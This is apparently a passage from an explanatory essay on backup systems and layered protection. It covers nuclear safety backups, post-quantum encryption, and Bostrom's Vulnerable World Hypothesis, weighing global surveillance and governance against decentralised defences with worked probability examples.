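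### How the American rule changed

The nuclear industry had long complained that the cost of separate backups, and uncertainty about when the NRC would demand them, discouraged plants from replacing ageing analogue equipment. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners widened the policy to let applicants use risk estimates to show that other measures are enough and, in some cases, do without a separate automatic backup. The NRC still expects the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system.

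This change is sensible where the risk would be low even if the software always failed. Suppose a plant needs a particular safety function once in 10,000 years, and operators would fail to perform it by hand one time in ten. Without working software, there would be an average of one accident every 100,000 years, so a second automatic system might be poor value.

If the plant needs the function every year, the same assumptions give an accident every ten years. The applicant would then have to show that the software almost never fails, and Butler and Finelli's argument about testing applies to that kind of claim. Risk estimates can therefore help identify where a backup is unnecessary, but they are a weak reason to omit one if they depend on a guess about shared software faults.

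### Choosing a backup that will work

A backup needs to rest on a different assumption from the method it backs up, which is hard to check. Cloudflare doubts that HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, and ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, are as independent as they seem. Both add a similar algebraic structure to their underlying problem, and one breakthrough might exploit it in both. Even without that structure, Cloudflare considers codes and lattices related. It says this is speculation, but the same quantum algorithm breaks both of the main older families of public-key encryption, which look less alike than codes and lattices do. A defender should ask what single discovery would defeat both methods, and put the question to people who are motivated to find one.

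Somebody also has to exercise the backup. If a device fails at an average rate of λ a year and only a test reveals the failure, then with a test every T years it is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to about

λT / 2

A relay that fails on average once in fifty years is unavailable about 1% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 9% if it is tested every ten years. Salem's backup worked partly because operators used it routinely. Using two encryption methods together has a similar advantage, because every connection tests both. But routine use reveals only faults that interrupt the service. The 2019 trial produced millions of measurements of SIKE's speed but did not reveal the mathematical weakness that later broke it.

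The time available for a switch varies widely. A reactor may need its backup within seconds, which is too soon for people to meet and decide. Encryption allows longer, but the switch has taken years. The first browser trial of a post-quantum method took place in 2016, and most human traffic to Cloudflare did not have such protection until nine years later. One cause was old network equipment that broke the connection if a browser's first message did not fit into one packet. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would otherwise have introduced the new encryption about five years earlier.

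In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed to have found a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, close to those ML-KEM relies on. Experts took ten days to find the fatal error. Cloudflare recalls that people briefly considered HQC as a replacement during that time, though a modified ML-KEM would still have performed much better than HQC. It concluded that "we have a lot of eggs in the lattices basket". If the attack had been real and had affected ML-KEM itself, a backup algorithm without a finished standard could not have helped quickly.

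Defenders can shorten the next switch by building systems that let them change the method by changing a setting. Goldberg and Voci point out in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* (2026) that the American order of June 2026 sets deadlines but doesn't require such systems. The order gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 for signatures.

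The second method also introduces its own faults. A draft standard for combining old and new signatures still had 18 variants in October 2025, down from 26 a year earlier. Programmers have to write and test each variant they support. In *Update of HQC*, an online discussion, one participant asked for a single format for HQC's secret keys because ML-KEM's two formats had caused confusion and possible security flaws.

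Letting users choose different methods also means that servers have to accept several, and an attacker who can interfere with a connection may push both sides into using the weakest. This happened in 2014 with an obsolete protocol that servers had kept for old customers. Goldberg and Voci therefore warn against countries requiring different algorithms. They add that makers of private-network equipment delayed the change by years because they had adopted incompatible methods, while web developers agreed on one pair and moved quickly. The technical objection is sound, although Cloudflare has a commercial interest in a single standard because its services are easier to run with one.

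If a nuclear plant's protection system shuts the reactor down by mistake once in ten years, adding a second automatic system with the same record doubles the number of needless shutdowns, each of which puts some strain on the plant. The second system also needs its own spare parts, test procedures and trained technicians. A simple backup that performs only the most important functions is often better than a second system as elaborate as the first.

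## Should the world rely on one protective regime or on several?

A power company can decide to pay for a second shutdown system, but nobody can make such a decision for the whole world. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the lack of anyone who can might eventually be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

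His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Governments have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their own security is at stake.
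- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

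| Type | Who does the damage | Bostrom's illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups | Nuclear weapons that anyone could make at home | Policing, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with a reason to strike | A nuclear war that favours whoever attacks first | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight harm for gain | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
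| 0 | People who mean no harm | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | More caution |

Bostrom considers two other remedies and finds them inadequate. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours holding back particular lines of research, including laser enrichment of uranium. Changing people's motives would do little against a Type 1 danger, because nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it takes to devastate civilisation. If that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of six bands, each ten times as large as the last, halving the number of would-be destroyers moves the world only 0.3 of a band and removes 5% of the risk. With three bands, it removes 10%. Bostrom also estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

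### Watching everybody

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

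A single protective regime would have to work extraordinarily well. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If they all tried to destroy a city and the regime stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. This would be terrible, but it would kill far less than 15% of humanity. If one attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, the regime would have to stop 99.991% of attempts to have an even chance of stopping all 8,000.

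It would also accuse innocent people. Wrongly accusing one person in ten thousand would mean about 800,000 false accusations, or a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would accept locking up that many innocent people once a few great cities had been destroyed.

Every country would need such a system, because a plotter could move to a country without one. Bostrom therefore wants a global institution that can compel reluctant states. He doubts that governments could build it in time once a danger was obvious, because negotiations can last decades and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. He suggests building the capacity for surveillance beforehand and leaving most of it unused.

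He says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, in proportion to how likely it is to be true. But he stops short of recommending them, because he leaves open whether they would be good on balance. His practical suggestions are much narrower, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

### When the protector is the danger

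Bostrom himself warns that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also accepts that keeping surveillance equipment on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would make oppression easier.

Capture of a world government is so serious because it might be permanent. If the chance of permanent capture is 1% per decade, it rises to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Separate states fall to tyrants more often, but their people can sometimes flee, and their neighbours can show that another way of life works. However, the same arithmetic applies to a world without such a government if it faces a 1% chance per decade of irreversible destruction. The choice depends largely on which of these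 chances is higher, and there is no good estimate of either.

A surveillance system also changes what attackers want, because someone who can no longer build a weapon unseen has a strong reason to seek a job running the system. And a government that has paid for the cameras can easily use them to monitor protest or unpopular opinions too.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that oppression may also create the people whom surveillance is meant to catch. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and that reducing totalitarianism would make the world safer without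 new policing.

The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how common it is. If, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling that number would probably raise the risk by a similarly small amount. A much stronger objection to universal surveillance is that a captured regime might itself do great harm.

### Three layers against extinction

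Bostrom looked for a general protection against black balls. A year later, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, asked how to divide money between different protections. They described three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets survivors carry on and rebuild. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is

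p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, but the effect of subtracting five percentage points depends on the factor. Taking five points off c halves p, taking them off g lowers p by a quarter, and taking them off e reduces p to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor the available money can halve the most times.

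Some factors are nearly impossible to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100%. Money is therefore better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

If all three layers have a decent chance of working, whether to spread the budget across them depends on its size. Suppose the first halving of the risk costs $1 billion through prevention, $2 billion through response and $4 billion through resilience, and each further halving through the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. With $1 billion, the best choice is to spend everything on prevention. With $17 billion, spreading the money buys three halvings through prevention, two through response and one through resilience, which cuts the risk to one sixty-fourth. Spending it all on prevention buys only four halvings, which cuts the risk to one sixteenth.

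This model is a stronger argument for several kinds of defence than for several authorities, since one world government could pay for all three layers. It also deals with extinction, while Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation. Food stores and shelters that let a tenth of humanity survive would prevent extinction, but 90% of people would still have died, six times his threshold for devastation. Resilience of this kind is worth much less to someone who mainly wants to avoid devastation.

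### One cause that weakens every layer

The factors g and e are conditional probabilities. g applies only to catastrophes that prevention has failed to stop, and e only to those that have also become global, so the formula does not assume that the layers fail independently. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave aside how strengthening one layer affects the others. As an example, they mention that travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

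Complacency is another possible interaction. Suppose worldwide surveillance cut c from 10% to 1%, but governments then neglected the other layers, so that g rose from 20% to 100% and e from 5% to 10%. By the formula, p would still be 0.1%. Anything short of such near-total neglect would leave the world safer from extinction than before. The risk of a false sense of security is therefore a reason to keep funding the other layers, but a rather weak reason to reject prevention.

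Causes that weaken all the layers of defence at once are more troubling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call them risk factors, and give the example of regional wars, which can damage global cooperation without threatening extinction themselves. They also cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the airport where they collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

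An invented case shows the size of the effect. Half of the time, the world is well governed and each layer fails 5% of the time. In the other half, it is badly governed and each layer fails 15% of the time. Each layer fails 10% of the time on average, which suggests an extinction risk of 0.1%. The true figure is

(0.05³ + 0.15³) / 2 = 0.175%

because three-quarters of the catastrophes happen under bad government, when the other layers are weak too. Measured correctly, g is 12.5% and e is 14%. An analyst who tested each layer separately and multiplied the averages would make the same mistake as the depot manager with two identical scanners.

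In this example, halving the time spent under bad government lowers the risk to about 0.094%, nearly as much as halving one of the layers would. This is a good argument for better global cooperation, but also a reason for caution about a single regime, because its decline would weaken all three layers everywhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that global coordination can also do harm, because closer ties between countries can spread failures if nobody manages them well.

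### Defence without a central authority

A different approach is to make protection so cheap and widespread that nobody has to watch everyone. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development covers part of this approach. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out a related idea, defensive acceleration or d/acc, in essays from 2023 and 2025. He favours protective technologies that don't depend on a central authority.

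Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sees considerable overlap between the two and says that Buterin emphasises getting the market to supply protection. Nielsen thinks neither has solved how to do this, because safety is largely a public good. He mentions new financial instruments and taxes on technologies that harm third parties, possibly including an "AI danger tax", but doesn't work out how to set a tax for harm that has not yet happened.

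Another of Nielsen's arguments best supports the decentralised approach. He once thought that the laws of physics and the current level of technology determined whether a simple recipe for mass destruction could exist. He now thinks other facts about the world matter too. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. If so, a discovery need not remain a black ball, because it might ruin one civilisation but do much less harm to another that already has good vaccines and clean air.

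Defenders have to install a protection almost everywhere, while an attacker may need to use the dangerous technology only once and in one place. Even if the two were invented in the same year, the world would be vulnerable for a long time before the protection was widely installed.

Defensive acceleration is weakest where one breach is enough to cause a global disaster. Suppose ten thousand laboratories could each release a pathogen that spreads worldwide, and each has a 99.99% chance of avoiding this over ten years. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is 63%. Better locks at some of the laboratories would hardly change this. Decentralised protection does far better when each part reduces harm on its own. For example, ventilation slows the spread of disease in one building even if the neighbouring buildings are poorly ventilated. Bostrom says that developing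 protection first is not a solution for dangers where attack keeps its advantage even after all the technology has matured.

Defenders also need to know which protections to develop. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible future technologies, as computer games do with their "tech trees", and identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a mechanic who can find a fault without knowing every part of the car. The comparison makes the task look too easy, because mechanics have seen the same car break down many times and nobody has yet seen a black ball. Nielsen points out that naming a dangerous possibility can be almost enough to bring it about, so a complete map would itself have to be kept secure.

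### Collapse without an attacker

These proposals mainly concern particular dangerous technologies. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that white and grey balls alone could bring down civilisation, because each new technology depends on others that may fail. If a system needs all of its parts, each added part raises the risk of failure, just as each alternative entry point does. With a hundred parts that each fail once in a thousand years, the system has about a 9.5% chance of failing each year. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from the neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may need satellites, imported chips and remote servers, which can fail for every farm at the same time.

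Shared parts can be hard to see. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had closed. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

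He doesn't expect companies to solve this. A company that fails loses at most everything it has, while the damage to others may be much greater, so it spends less on reliability than society would want. Moderate spending can even increase the danger, because rarer failures give people time to build larger systems on top of a weakness before anyone notices it.

Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough for complete collapse approaches certainty. That is much more than his evidence supports. He says collapse requires that there be no simpler system to go back to, that failures be rare enough for complexity to build up, and that they spread or share a cause. He shows that each of these can happen, but his examples are all far smaller than a collapse of civilisation, and the car industry survived the loss of its pigment. He also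 accepts that cheaper redundancy or better methods of finding faults could reverse the trend.

Even the weaker claim matters here, because preventive policing does nothing against a danger that has no culprit. Manheim thinks global governance, limits on some technologies and research into more robust ones could plausibly help. But a global monitoring network would be another system that everything else depended on. If banks, laboratories and airports could not open without its approval, a faulty update to it, like CrowdStrike's, could close them all.

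### A danger that anyone could unleash

Suppose a discovery lets any competent person make a pathogen that could spread worldwide. The argument for a common regime is strongest here, since one permissive country would be enough for disaster. But policing alone is unlikely to be enough, because if 8,000 people tried to make such a pathogen, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

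Response can deal with some of the rest. If health services have a 99% chance of containing each outbreak, and the outbreaks are independent, they have a 92% chance of containing all eight. Without the policing, they would face 8,000 outbreaks and almost certainly fail to contain at least one. Policing alone would also fail, because it would leave eight outbreaks uncontained. Each layer makes the other much more valuable, as multiplying c by g implies.

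If making the pathogen still requires synthetic DNA, Bostrom's suggestion of a few closely monitored suppliers would restrict access to it without intruding on most people's lives. The panopticon, with a camera around everyone's neck, would become relevant only if the pathogen could be made from common household ingredients. No known technology combines such easily obtained ingredients with such destructive power, so the case for universal surveillance depends on a discovery that may never come, unlike the case for supervising suppliers and preparing for outbreaks.

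### A danger that only states could unleash

If only large states can build the weapon, watching private citizens would do little to help. Bostrom suspects that such surveillance could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. His remedy is a global authority that orders every state to disarm and either inspects them all or keeps some weapons itself in case one of them cheats.

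Governments managed only limited disarmament during the Cold War and relied instead on deterrence. Many strategists believe that deterrence became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could strike back after any attack. Variety in their forces helped, because a first strike might destroy missiles in fixed silos, but submarines were much harder to find. The United States also briefly kept armed bombers in the air, but this was expensive and increased the risk of accidents.

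That record is hard to interpret. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, so the variety may have given less protection than people thought. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, but some scholars, such as John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Anyone who accepts Kennedy's figure has a strong reason to want a safer arrangement than rival states with different kinds of missile.

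Nuclear weapons are a problem for defensive acceleration. Bostrom doubts that any technology can protect people from them, and a shield that did work could make war more likely if one side got it first, because that side could attack without fearing retaliation. Shelters and food stores are less provocative. They are worth having, along with reliable communication between rivals, whether or not a global authority ever exists.

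### A danger from the regime itself

If a faction seized a world authority that controlled the most dangerous technologies, or the authority's experts made a serious mistake, more policing or governance of the same kind would strengthen whoever was in charge. Bostrom would even count protection imposed by one dominant superpower as sufficient in theory, but this would leave the rest of the world with very little defence against that superpower.

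He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the surveillance system can operate. For example, five bodies might hold keys, each with a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Abuses that succeed | Emergencies in which the system fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Almost none |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
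| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three keys is a good compromise if the five bodies decide independently, but a political party that controls three of them controls the system.

Several regimes protect better against capture than one does, and they can still share rules. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, share one prohibition and one body of inspectors but keep their own police and courts. An error in the shared rules would affect every member, but a tyrant who took over the inspectorate would not gain control of any member's army. However, some governments will enforce the rules badly, and the harm could be enormous if a pathogen needs only one release.

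Separate governments also have to remain independent in practice. If a dozen regional authorities bought their monitoring software from the same company, somebody who gained control of that company could stop all twelve from detecting threats.
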